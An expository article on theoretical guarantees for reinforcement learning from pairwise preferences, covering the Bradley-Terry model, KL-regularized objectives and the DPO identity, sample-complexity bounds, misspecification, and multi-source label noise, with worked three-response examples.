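# Theoretical guarantees for reinforcement learning from pairwise preferences

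## What a guarantee for learning from preferences states

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a system from judgements of the form "this response is better than that one", instead of the numerical reward used in ordinary reinforcement learning. Its best-known use is fine-tuning large language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Theorems about it generally state that, under certain assumptions about the judges and the data, a particular algorithm returns a system whose quality is at most ε below that of some comparison system, with probability at least 1 − δ. Such a theorem relates the number of labels, which take time and money to collect, to the size of the remaining error, but its usefulness depends on how it defines its terms.

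### Prompts, responses and labels

A prompt $x$ comes from some distribution $\rho$. A policy $\pi$ gives each possible response $a$ a probability $\pi(a \mid x)$, so a language model is a policy. Before preference training, developers already have a model, usually one fine-tuned on written demonstrations, which is called the reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. To collect one data point, the developer draws a prompt, draws two responses to it, usually from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, asks a person or another model which is better, and records the answer.

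*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a real record of this kind from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. The question is who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, and the judge prefers the second answer. The record does not show how much better the second answer is, or whether either answer is good.

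Much of the theory treats the whole response as a single action. The problem is then a contextual bandit, with one decision per prompt that doesn't affect later prompts. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) instead treats each token as an action and the full response as a trajectory. The difference hardly matters for the definitions here, because the judge sees complete responses either way.

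To get from labels to something a policy can maximize, the theory assumes a hidden reward function $r^\star(x,a)$ and a link function $\Phi$, an increasing function that turns a reward difference into a preference probability:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \Phi\big(r^\star(x,a) - r^\star(x,b)\big).$$

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow any increasing $\Phi$. Most papers fix it to the sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which gives the Bradley-Terry model:

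$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^\star(x,a)}}{e^{r^\star(x,a)} + e^{r^\star(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r^\star(x,a) - r^\star(x,b)\big).$$

Under this model, each response wins half the time when the reward gap is 0. The better response wins 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 99.3% when it is 5.

The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so only differences can be learned. Adding any number $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $x$ leaves every preference probability unchanged, and the number can differ between prompts. Therefore, no number of such labels can show whether the best answer to one prompt has a higher reward than the worst answer to another. The labels do determine the scale of the rewards once the link function is fixed, because doubling the rewards changes the probabilities, for example from 73% to 88%.

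The missing constant $c(x)$ doesn't affect the choice of policy. A policy picks among responses to the same prompt, so $c(x)$ adds the same amount to every policy's score. The constant does affect how algorithms handle uncertainty. Zhan and colleagues score each candidate policy relative to a baseline distribution of responses, because their data limit the error in reward differences but don't determine the reward of a single response.

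An example with one prompt and three possible responses illustrates the later quantities. Responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the reference policy writes them with probabilities 0.01, 0.50 and 0.49. Judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model prefer A to B with probability 0.73, A to C with probability 0.88, and B to C with probability 0.73. If the developer collects 1,000 pairs from the reference policy, about 490 compare B with C, and about 490 more are useless because they contain the same response twice. Only about 20 compare A with B or C, so the data contain the least information about the best response.

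### Fixed data, fresh data and the ways to count error

In the offline setting, the algorithm receives a fixed set of $n$ comparisons and cannot collect more. In the online setting, training proceeds in $T$ rounds. In each round, the current policy helps generate a new pair of responses, a judge labels the pair, and the algorithm updates the policy on all the comparisons collected so far. If the comparisons so far suggest that A is good, an online learner can generate more A's and have them judged, while an offline learner has only its original 20 comparisons to work with.

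The quality of a policy is its expected true reward, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\, a \sim \pi}[r^\star(x,a)]$. Suboptimality is the gap between a comparator policy and the learned policy $\hat\pi$:

$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}}) - J(\hat\pi).$$

The comparator can differ between theorems, so it needs checking in each one. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) defines suboptimality against the optimal policy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) allows any comparator and gives a stronger guarantee for comparators that the data represent well. In the example, the policy that always answers A earns 2 and the reference policy earns 0.52, so the reference policy has suboptimality 1.48 against "always A" and zero against itself. A guarantee of only matching the reference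 policy is therefore easy to satisfy, since returning that policy is enough.

Regret, the online counterpart of suboptimality, is the sum of the suboptimalities of all the policies used over the $T$ rounds. *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits* (2021) gives the classical form for the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of $k$ options ("arms"). In that form, regret is the sum over all steps of the difference between the best arm's mean reward and the mean reward of the arm picked. Regret counts every poor response given during learning, so it is the right measure if real users receive those responses. If the developer only cares about the final model, suboptimality is enough.

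Dividing a regret bound by the number of policies $T$ gives a bound on the suboptimality of the best one, because the best policy is at least as good as the average. Regret that grows like $\sqrt{T}$ therefore yields error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. This bound does not identify which policy is best. The algorithm of Xie and colleagues returns the policy with the highest regularized reward, and they suggest using held-out validation data to choose it.

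The same guarantee can be stated as a sample complexity, the number of comparisons needed to bring the error down to ε. If the error falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$, the sample complexity is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The error ε is measured in units of reward. In the Bradley-Terry model, if the rewards of two responses differ by 0.1, judges prefer the better one 52.5% of the time.

### The KL-regularized objective and the identity behind DPO

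Practitioners rarely maximize an estimated reward on its own, because the estimate is unreliable for responses that the data hardly contain. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = J(\pi) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under $\pi$ of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Some papers write $\eta$ for $1/\beta$.

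This objective has an exact solution. Fix a prompt, and suppose that the reference policy gives every response some probability, however small. Define

$$\pi^\star_\beta(a \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)\, e^{r^\star(x,a)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)\, e^{r^\star(x,a)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r^\star(x,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^\star_\beta(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

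Substituting this expression for the reward into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^\star_\beta)$ for the given prompt. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and is zero only at $\pi = \pi^\star_\beta$. So $\pi^\star_\beta$ is the unique optimum, and the expression for the reward is an identity in which the reward equals $\beta$ times the log ratio of the optimal policy to the reference policy, plus a constant for the prompt.

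For the three-response example the optimum looks like this:

| | Reward | Reference policy | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.2 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.998 |
| B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| C | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| Expected reward | | 0.52 | 0.78 | 1.75 | 2.00 |

At β = 0.2, the scaled log ratios are 0.86 for A, −0.14 for B and −1.14 for C. They are exactly 1 apart, like the rewards, and adding the constant $\beta \log Z = 1.14$ to each recovers the rewards 2, 1 and 0.

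Preference labels cannot determine a constant that depends only on the prompt, and here they do not need to. In the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels, and with it goes a sum over all possible responses that nobody could compute for a language model. Rafailov and colleagues built *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, on this cancellation. DPO puts the log ratio in the place of the reward in the Bradley-Terry likelihood and searches over policies directly. With $a_+$ for the preferred response and $a_-$ for the other, it minimizes

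$$-\sum_{(x,a_+,a_-)} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_- \mid x)}\right).$$

The older method first fits a reward function by maximum likelihood, choosing the one under which the observed labels are most probable, and then trains a policy on that reward with reinforcement learning. Direct alignment methods, such as DPO, fit the policy to the labels in one step.

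Xie and colleagues prove the identity for whole trajectories when each action has a predictable effect, as in text generation, where appending a token to a text always gives the same longer text. They note that the identity fails for individual trajectories in environments with random transitions, so a theorem about DPO-style losses does not carry over to, for example, a robot without further work.

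Some theorems bound the gap in $J_\beta$ and others the gap in $J$, and the difference can be large. At β = 1 a policy can have zero suboptimality in the regularized sense and still answer A only 4% of the time, which leaves it 1.22 short of "always A" in true reward. A short argument limits the damage. Since $\pi^\star_\beta$ maximizes $J_\beta$, for any policy $\pi$

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^\star_\beta) \le \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

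For "always A" the divergence is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$, so at β = 0.2 the shortfall is at most 0.92 (the actual value is 0.25). A regularized guarantee therefore gives an ordinary one when β is small, provided the bound does not grow too large as β shrinks. Xie and colleagues stress this condition and prove that naive online DPO can need a number of rounds exponential in $1/\beta$.

### One bound, term by term

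The main offline theorem of Zhan and colleagues is a good specimen. Simplified to a finite class $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, it runs: with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{c \; C^2 \; \kappa^2 \; \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The guarantee requires the preference model to be correct, the rewards to be bounded, and the true reward to lie in $\mathcal{R}$ (realizability). It applies only to one algorithm, which picks the policy that does best under the least favourable reward still consistent with the data.

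The error bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. This holds whatever the other terms are, which makes it the most dependable thing a planner can take from the bound.

Lowering the failure probability δ takes few extra labels. With a million candidate rewards, going from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.01 raises the logarithm from 16.8 to 18.4, which means about 10% more labels. But δ covers only bad luck in the draw of prompts, responses and labels, not the chance that the judges fail to follow the Bradley-Terry model, which is probably the larger worry for a real project.

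Class size also enters through a logarithm, so multiplying the number of candidates by a thousand adds only about 7 to $\log|\mathcal{R}|$. Classes of neural networks or linear models contain infinitely many functions, so the theory replaces $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ with another measure of complexity. If the reward is a linear function of $d$ fixed features, this measure grows roughly in proportion to $d$; Zhu and colleagues use $d + \log(1/\delta)$ in their bound. Liu and colleagues list feature dimensions of 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B, so the larger model would need about twice as many labels. This assumes that the network is frozen and only a final linear layer is trained, but Zhu and colleagues point out that the developers of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, kept training the features as well.

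The coverage factor $C$ measures how well the data represent the responses that the comparator would give. In the example, "always A" gives A 100 times the probability that the reference policy does, and $C^2$ can be as large as that ratio. A planner can change this term more directly than any other, by changing where the responses come from. If half of the compared responses came from a source that writes A 20% of the time, A would make up about 10% of the pool and the ratio would fall to about 10. The bound would then require about a tenth as many labels.

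The link factor κ is one over the smallest slope of the link function on the reward range $R_{\max}$, the largest possible reward difference between two responses. For the sigmoid, $\kappa = 2 + e^{R_{\max}} + e^{-R_{\max}}$. The factor appears because lopsided comparisons carry little information about the size of a reward gap. If judges prefer one response 99.3% of the time, it may take hundreds of labels to see one disagreement, and a gap of 5 looks much like a gap of 6. At $R_{\max} = 2$, κ is 9.5, and at $R_{\max} = 5$ it is 150. The number of labels required scales with κ², so the wider range multiplies it by about 250. Xie and colleagues wrote in 2024 that every earlier guarantee for the Bradley-Terry model, offline or online, depended exponentially on $R_{\max}$ in this way. Zhu and colleagues put the slope itself, written γ, in the denominator, so a small γ corresponds to a large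 κ.

Last comes $c$, a "universal constant" that does not depend on the problem and to which the theorem assigns no value.

With a thousand candidate rewards, δ = 0.05, $R_{\max} = 2$, $C^2 = 100$ and a target error of 0.1, the formula gives about nine million comparisons, times $c$, for a problem with one prompt and three responses. A back-of-envelope calculation for the same problem gives roughly 2,000, because about twenty comparisons of A with B are enough to put the estimated gap two standard errors above zero, and one pair in a hundred from the reference policy compares A with B. The bound is so much larger because it has to hold for every problem with the same coverage, reward range and class size, including much harder ones. This makes it nearly useless for deciding how many comparisons to collect, but it is much better for comparing plans. For instance, it can show that a better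 source of responses can be worth more than ten times the labels.

Online bounds have the same parts. In the theorem of Xie and colleagues, $T$ replaces $n$, and the error again falls like $1/\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms. The class now consists of policies, and the link factor is $e^{2R_{\max}}$. The important change is in the coverage factor, which offline bounds base on the data already collected. The online bound instead uses the coverage that the best possible data distribution would achieve for the whole policy class, so a rare good response need not make the bound large.

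### From dueling bandits to online direct alignment

The theory is older than its use on language models. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* traces it to Yue and colleagues in 2009 and to information retrieval, where the question was which of two search rankings a user likes better. <br>

In a dueling bandit, the learner picks a pair of arms each round and sees only the winner, drawn at random according to a matrix of pairwise preference probabilities (*Versatile Dueling Bandits*, 2022). No reward function needs to exist, so "the best arm" has several reasonable definitions, as *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) points out. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013) used the evaluation of search rankers as its test case. When Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier surveyed the field in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), it had enough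 competing assumptions about the preferences to need a taxonomy.

A separate line of work began in reinforcement learning. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, and the name RLHF, which at first referred to the same idea, came a decade later. The two lines were combined around 2020, when Novoseller and colleagues and Xu and colleagues analysed comparisons between whole trajectories in small, tabular problems. Pacchiano and colleagues extended the analysis to linear rewards in *Dueling RL* (2021). Most of this work studied online learning and sought bounds on regret.

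Language-model developers mostly had a fixed dataset of comparisons, and no theorem covered that case until 2023, when Zhu and colleagues proved one for linear rewards. They also gave an example with four responses in which the greedy policy for the maximum-likelihood reward stays at least 0.1 short of optimal on average, however much data it gets. Zhan and colleagues extended the guarantee to general reward classes the same year, and they cite Zhu and colleagues' paper as the only earlier offline guarantee. DPO was also published in 2023, but its central result was the identity that expresses the reward in terms of the policy, and it did not bound the number of labels needed.

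Theorists worked on that gap in 2024. Huang and colleagues changed the link between policy and reward in the offline DPO loss and proved a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover the comparator, not other policies. For the online setting, Xie and colleagues added one exploration term to the loss and obtained the bound in $T$ described above. Two other groups had posted similar terms shortly before. According to Xie and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues gave no sample-complexity guarantee, while Cen and colleagues proved one only for linear contextual bandits, with an exponential dependence on the regularization parameter.

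## Choosing a preference model and checking realizability

Most guarantees for preference learning assume that the preference model is correct and that realizability holds. Either assumption can fail while the training loss falls normally, so a normal loss curve is no evidence that either one holds.

Comparisons among three responses can contradict the Bradley-Terry model. Under the model, the log-odds that one response is preferred to another, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, equal the difference in their rewards. Because reward differences add, the log-odds of A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. Cyclic preferences violate this condition, and so do many transitive ones.

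### Reward realizability and policy realizability

Reward realizability means that the true reward $r^\star$ lies in the class $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions. Since labels determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, $\mathcal{R}$ only needs to contain $r^\star(x,a) + c(x)$ for some function $c$. Policy realizability means that the optimal regularized policy $\pi^\star_\beta$ lies in the class $\Pi$ of candidate policies.

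The DPO identity turns one condition into the other. Give each policy in $\Pi$ an implicit reward,

$$r_\pi(x,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)},$$

and collect these into a class $\mathcal{R}_\Pi$. If $\Pi$ contains $\pi^\star_\beta$, then $\mathcal{R}_\Pi$ contains $r^\star$ up to a constant for each prompt. Conversely, if some $r_\pi$ equals $r^\star$ up to such a constant, then $\pi$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r^\star/\beta}$, which makes it $\pi^\star_\beta$.

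This equivalence holds between a policy class and the reward class built from it at a fixed β. It is not guaranteed when a developer picks a reward network and a language model separately. Changing β changes the policy that $\Pi$ has to contain, even if the true reward stays the same. In the three-response example, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 4% at β = 1 and 75% at β = 0.2, so a class of policies that never give A more than 10% contains the optimum only at β = 1.

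In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) study rewards that are linear in a set of reward features and policies that are loglinear, meaning that their log-probabilities are linear in a set of policy features, apart from normalization. They prove that the optimal regularized policy for these rewards is loglinear if the reference policy is loglinear and every reward feature is a linear combination of policy features. When the two sets of features coincide, the optimal policy's parameter vector is the reference policy's vector plus the reward vector divided by β. A policy class with a fixed bound on the parameter vector's length therefore excludes the optimal policy once β is small enough.

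Realizability also depends on the regularizer. Huang and colleagues' modified offline DPO loss gives a different optimal policy for the same reward and β, so policy realizability under the KL penalty doesn't guarantee the condition their theorem needs.

For language models there is a further reason to doubt that the two conditions hold together. A reward model reads a finished response, whereas a policy chooses each token $t$ after seeing only the prompt and the text $s$ so far. The optimal regularized policy chooses it with probability

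$$\pi^\star_\beta(t \mid x, s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t \mid x, s)\, \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r^\star/\beta} \mid x, s, t\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r^\star/\beta} \mid x, s\big]},$$

where the expectations run over the ways in which the reference policy could finish the response. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, a reward model only has to check the answer. The policy has to know, from the first token on, how likely each continuation is to end in a correct answer. A network could easily be large enough for the first task and too small for the second.

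### Bounds on rewards and on log ratios

The reward range $R_{\max}$ limits how strongly the judges' true preferences can favor one response over another. Analyses of direct alignment usually need a second bound. For example, Xie and colleagues assume that $|\beta \log(\pi(a \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x))| \le V_{\max}$ for every candidate policy and every response.

The optimal policy automatically meets this bound with $V_{\max} = R_{\max}$, because its implicit reward is $r^\star$ minus a kind of average of $r^\star$, so the extra assumption restricts only the other policies in the class. Labels carry little information about the size of a large reward gap, whether implicit or true, so a class with unbounded ratios can contain policies that fit the data well but behave very differently.

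"Always A" violates the bound for any finite $V_{\max}$ because it gives B and C zero probability. Long responses can also make $V_{\max}$ large. If a candidate policy's log-probability differs from the reference policy's by 0.1 per token over 500 tokens, the log ratio is 50, and at β = 0.1 the implicit reward is 5. A developer can compute these ratios for the responses they have. $R_{\max}$ is harder to estimate because it depends on the judges' preferences, and near-unanimous labels show only that it is large.

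### What the fit converges to when the model is wrong

Suppose that a fraction $w_{x,a,b}$ of the data compares responses $a$ and $b$ to prompt $x$, and that judges prefer $a$ with probability $p_{x,a,b}$. The average negative log-likelihood of a reward function splits into the entropy of the labels, which no choice of reward can change, and a KL divergence. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood therefore finds

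$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{x,a,b} w_{x,a,b}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{x,a,b} \,\big\|\, \sigma(r(x,a) - r(x,b))\big),$$

where the divergence is between two coin flips with the given probabilities. If the preference model is right and the reward is realizable, the true reward makes every term zero, whatever the weights. Otherwise the fit has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others, and the weights set the terms of that trade.

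Pooling annotators is enough to cause this. Suppose that half of the annotators have rewards 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half are indifferent, so that the average rewards are 2, 1 and 0, as before. Every annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model. The first half prefer A to B and B to C 88% of the time, and A to C 98% of the time, while the indifferent half choose at random. The pooled probabilities are 69% for A over B, 69% for B over C and 74% for A over C, with log-odds of 0.80, 0.80 and 1.05. Under a single reward function, the last figure would be the sum of the first two, 1.60. The pooled log-odds can't be that high because the indifferent annotators cap every pooled probability at 75%, or log-odds of 1.10.

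The table gives the rewards that maximum likelihood finds for several ways of sampling pairs, with unlimited labels and a free reward parameter for each response. The last column is the probability of A under the resulting optimal policy, computed with the reference policy from the earlier example (0.01, 0.50 and 0.49) and β = 0.2.

| Pairs in the data | Fitted A − B | Fitted B − C | Fitted A − C | Probability of A |
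|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.52 |
| All three equally often | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 0.31 |
| Drawn from the reference policy | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.36 | 0.25 |
| A–B and A–C only | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.46 |
| B–C and A–C only | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.06 |

The average rewards would give A a probability of 0.75, and no row is close to that value. More labels would not help, and neither would a larger reward network, because the reward class already contains every reward function. DPO with an unrestricted policy class would return the same policies.

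Every row ranks the responses correctly, so a developer who only wanted the top response would lose nothing in this example. But the KL-regularized objective also uses the sizes of the reward gaps, which pooling distorts. One remedy is to record who gave each label and fit a separate reward for each annotator or group. This takes many more labels, and the developer still has to decide how to combine the rewards.

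### When the policy class is too small

DPO maximizes the same likelihood with $\mathcal{R}_\Pi$ in place of $\mathcal{R}$, so it also returns a closest fit that depends on the pairs. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves this and shows how badly DPO can fail even when the judges follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

Their example has one prompt and three responses, here called D, E and F, with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. The policy class has one parameter, θ, and gives D, E and F probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can raise D's probability only by lowering E's. The implicit rewards are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0, up to a constant, and no θ reproduces the gaps between the true rewards.

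If nearly all the data compare D with F, DPO matches their reward gap of 1 by setting $\beta\theta$ to about 1. At β = 1, the resulting policy gives D a probability of 67% and E, the best response, only 9%. Its expected reward is 1.85, below the reference policy's 2.00. If nearly all the data compare D with E instead, DPO sets $\beta\theta$ to −0.5 and the expected reward rises to 2.20. Two-stage RLHF, the older method with a separate reward model, would improve on the reference policy in both cases if its reward model is accurate.

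Gopalan and colleagues conclude that covering every response is not sufficient for DPO to succeed, since the reference policy in this example covers all three equally well. That is right, but the failure also requires the pairs to be sampled unevenly. Pairs drawn from this reference policy would contain the three comparisons equally often, which gives a $\beta\theta$ of about −0.43 and an expected reward of 2.17 at β = 1. The example is therefore most relevant to filtered datasets and those that come from other models. Their general analysis applies only to policies close to the reference policy, which means large β, although the reversal in this example occurs at any β.

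AuxDPO fixes this by adding a free correction to the implicit reward of each response in the data. A penalty restricts these corrections to ones that would not change the policy chosen by two-stage RLHF, at least near the reference policy. In the example, the permitted corrections add the same amount to D and E. Adding 1.5 to both and setting $\beta\theta = -0.5$ reproduces all three true gaps, so the comparisons with F no longer push θ in the wrong direction.

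The AuxDPO experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The gain is large, but the main comparison covers only other direct methods, so it doesn't establish that AuxDPO closes the gap to two-stage RLHF or that misspecification caused that gap.

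### Reward models against direct policy optimization

When the reward and policy classes are both correct, the choice between two-stage RLHF and DPO depends mainly on dimension. Nika and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds for their linear setting. Ignoring constants, coverage and the error from regularization itself, two-stage RLHF has error of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ and DPO has error of order $d_P/(\beta n)$, where $d_R$ and $d_P$ are the numbers of reward and policy features.

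Suppose both dimensions are 100 and β = 0.1. With 1,000 comparisons, the expressions are 0.32 for RLHF and 1.0 for DPO. They are equal at 10,000 comparisons, and at 40,000 DPO's is smaller, at 0.025 against 0.05. At a fixed β, however, the KL penalty causes a shortfall in true reward that doesn't shrink with more data. To remove it, β has to fall as $n$ grows. The best choice that Nika and colleagues find, β of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, brings DPO's error to order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. The two methods then differ only in whether the error depends on the reward dimension or the policy dimension, which favours a separate reward model when the reward has far fewer features than the policy.

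Nika and colleagues also consider the case where the true reward is not linear and the best linear reward is off by at most $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ on any response. RLHF then has an extra error of up to $2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ that more data cannot remove. DPO's extra error is the smaller of that amount and a term of order $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^\star} \| \pi^\star_\beta)$, where $\pi_{\theta^\star}$ is the best loglinear policy. They point out that this term vanishes as $\beta$ shrinks, assuming the divergence stays bounded.

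The guarantee depends mostly on that assumption. By the algebra behind the DPO identity, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi^\star_\beta)$ is exactly how far a policy $\pi$ falls short of the optimal regularized reward, so the term vanishes only if the policy class contains nearly optimal policies for small β. The class that never gives A more than 10% probability contains no such policies. Its best policy earns at most 1.1 against an optimum of 2, so as β shrinks the term approaches 0.9 and the divergence grows without limit. DPO avoids the errors of a poor reward class, but it needs a good policy class to benefit.

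*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the routes across all combinations of correct and incorrect classes. The results below assume exact optimization and unlimited data on well-spread pairs.

| | Policy class contains the optimum | Policy class misses the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward class contains the true reward** | Both routes find the optimum | Two-stage RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO may not |
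| **Reward class misses the true reward** | DPO finds the optimum; two-stage RLHF may not | Either route can win |

When the reward and policy classes are misspecified in matching ways, they find that an online version of DPO, which collects new comparisons from the current policy, can outperform both RLHF and standard DPO. With limited data, they find an advantage for reward models even when neither class is misspecified. In a problem they construct, where the true reward has a hidden sparse structure, RLHF needs significantly fewer samples than DPO to recover a useful reward. For language models, the token-by-token formula above makes the upper right cell of the table seem more likely than the lower left one, but nobody can directly check whether the true reward or the optimal policy belongs to its class.

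### Several imperfect sources of labels

Pooling annotators distorts a reward even with unlimited data. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much distortion an algorithm can tolerate when it learns online from $M$ sources, which can be people, reward models or automatic checks.

Learning runs for $K$ episodes. In each one, the algorithm produces one trajectory with its current policy and one with a fixed reference policy, and every source labels the pair. An ideal judge would prefer the new trajectory with probability $p^\star_k$, determined by the true reward, while source $m$ does so with probability $p^m_k$. Each source has to stay within a deviation budget ω:

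$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big|p^m_k - p^\star_k\big| \le \omega.$$

Regret here is the sum of the shortfalls in the probability that the ideal judge prefers the policy's trajectory to the reference trajectory, so it cannot exceed $K$.

Up to logarithms, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $\max\{\sqrt{K/M},\, \omega\}$. Averaging over $M$ independent labels reduces the ordinary label noise behind the $\sqrt{K/M}$ term. Shi and colleagues derive the $\omega$ term from two problems with two actions each. A different action is better in each problem, by $\omega/K$ in preference probability, but all the sources answer at random in both. These answers stay within the budget, and the algorithm cannot use them to tell the problems apart. It therefore picks the worse action about half the time and accumulates regret of about $\omega/2$.

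Their algorithm nearly matches the lower bound when the effects of actions are known, as in text generation. For rewards linear in $d$ features, its regret is of order $d\sqrt{K/M} + d\omega$. The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons on which the plausible reward functions still differ widely, because a biased label can change the fit most there. They also show that an optimistic algorithm that pools the labels and treats all label errors as random noise can have regret of order $\omega\sqrt{K}$ (capped at $K$), however many sources it has. If the effects of actions are unknown, the upper bound has an additional term of order $\sqrt{K}$ that extra sources don't reduce, since they add labels but no further observations of the environment.

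The budget is strict. Distortion starts to dominate noise when ω exceeds about $\sqrt{K/M}$, which is an average deviation of $1/\sqrt{KM}$ per episode. With four sources, that is 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 episodes and 0.05 for a million. A source that is off by a constant amount needs a budget proportional to $K$, and the regret bound then grows in proportion to $K$ too. If the engaged annotators in the pooled example count as ideal judges, an indifferent annotator is off by 38 percentage points on every comparison of A with B, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee there.

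An automated judge can exceed the allowed deviation even if it never ranks two responses wrongly. If the ideal judge would prefer the better response 73% of the time, a deterministic model that always picks it deviates by 27 percentage points. The developer also has to supply an upper limit on ω in advance. Shi and colleagues suggest $\sqrt{K/M}$, which preserves the noise-only rate if the true deviation is smaller. If it is larger, they guarantee only the trivial bound that regret is at most $K$.

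## Estimating the reward by maximum likelihood

If the preference model is correct and the reward class contains the true reward, maximum likelihood recovers the reward differences in the data as the number of labels goes to infinity. With only $n$ labels, an offline guarantee must first bound how far the fitted reward can be from the true one.

Write $a_i^+$ for the preferred response in comparison $i$ and $a_i^-$ for the other. The log-likelihood of a reward function is

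$$\ell_n(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \Phi\big(r(x_i,a_i^+) - r(x_i,a_i^-)\big),$$

and the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat r$ is the candidate that makes this largest. With the sigmoid as link function, $-\ell_n(r)/n$ is the usual training loss for reward models. If the reward is linear in fixed features, this loss is convex and gradient descent can find its minimum. Neural networks offer no such assurance, but the theorems assume that training succeeds anyway.

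### From likelihoods to preference probabilities

The proof by Zhan and colleagues compares each candidate with the truth through a likelihood ratio. Fix a candidate $r$, and let $P_r(o)$ be the probability that it gives to label $o$ for some pair of responses. Since the judges produce labels with probabilities $P_{r^\star}(o)$, the expected ratio is exactly 1:

$$\sum_o P_{r^\star}(o)\, \frac{P_r(o)}{P_{r^\star}(o)} = \sum_o P_r(o) = 1.$$

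The comparisons are independent, so the product of all $n$ ratios also has expectation 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with expectation 1 exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most δ. Dividing δ equally among the candidates in $\mathcal{R}$ then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all of them at once,

$$\ell_n(r) - \ell_n(r^\star) \le \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta).$$

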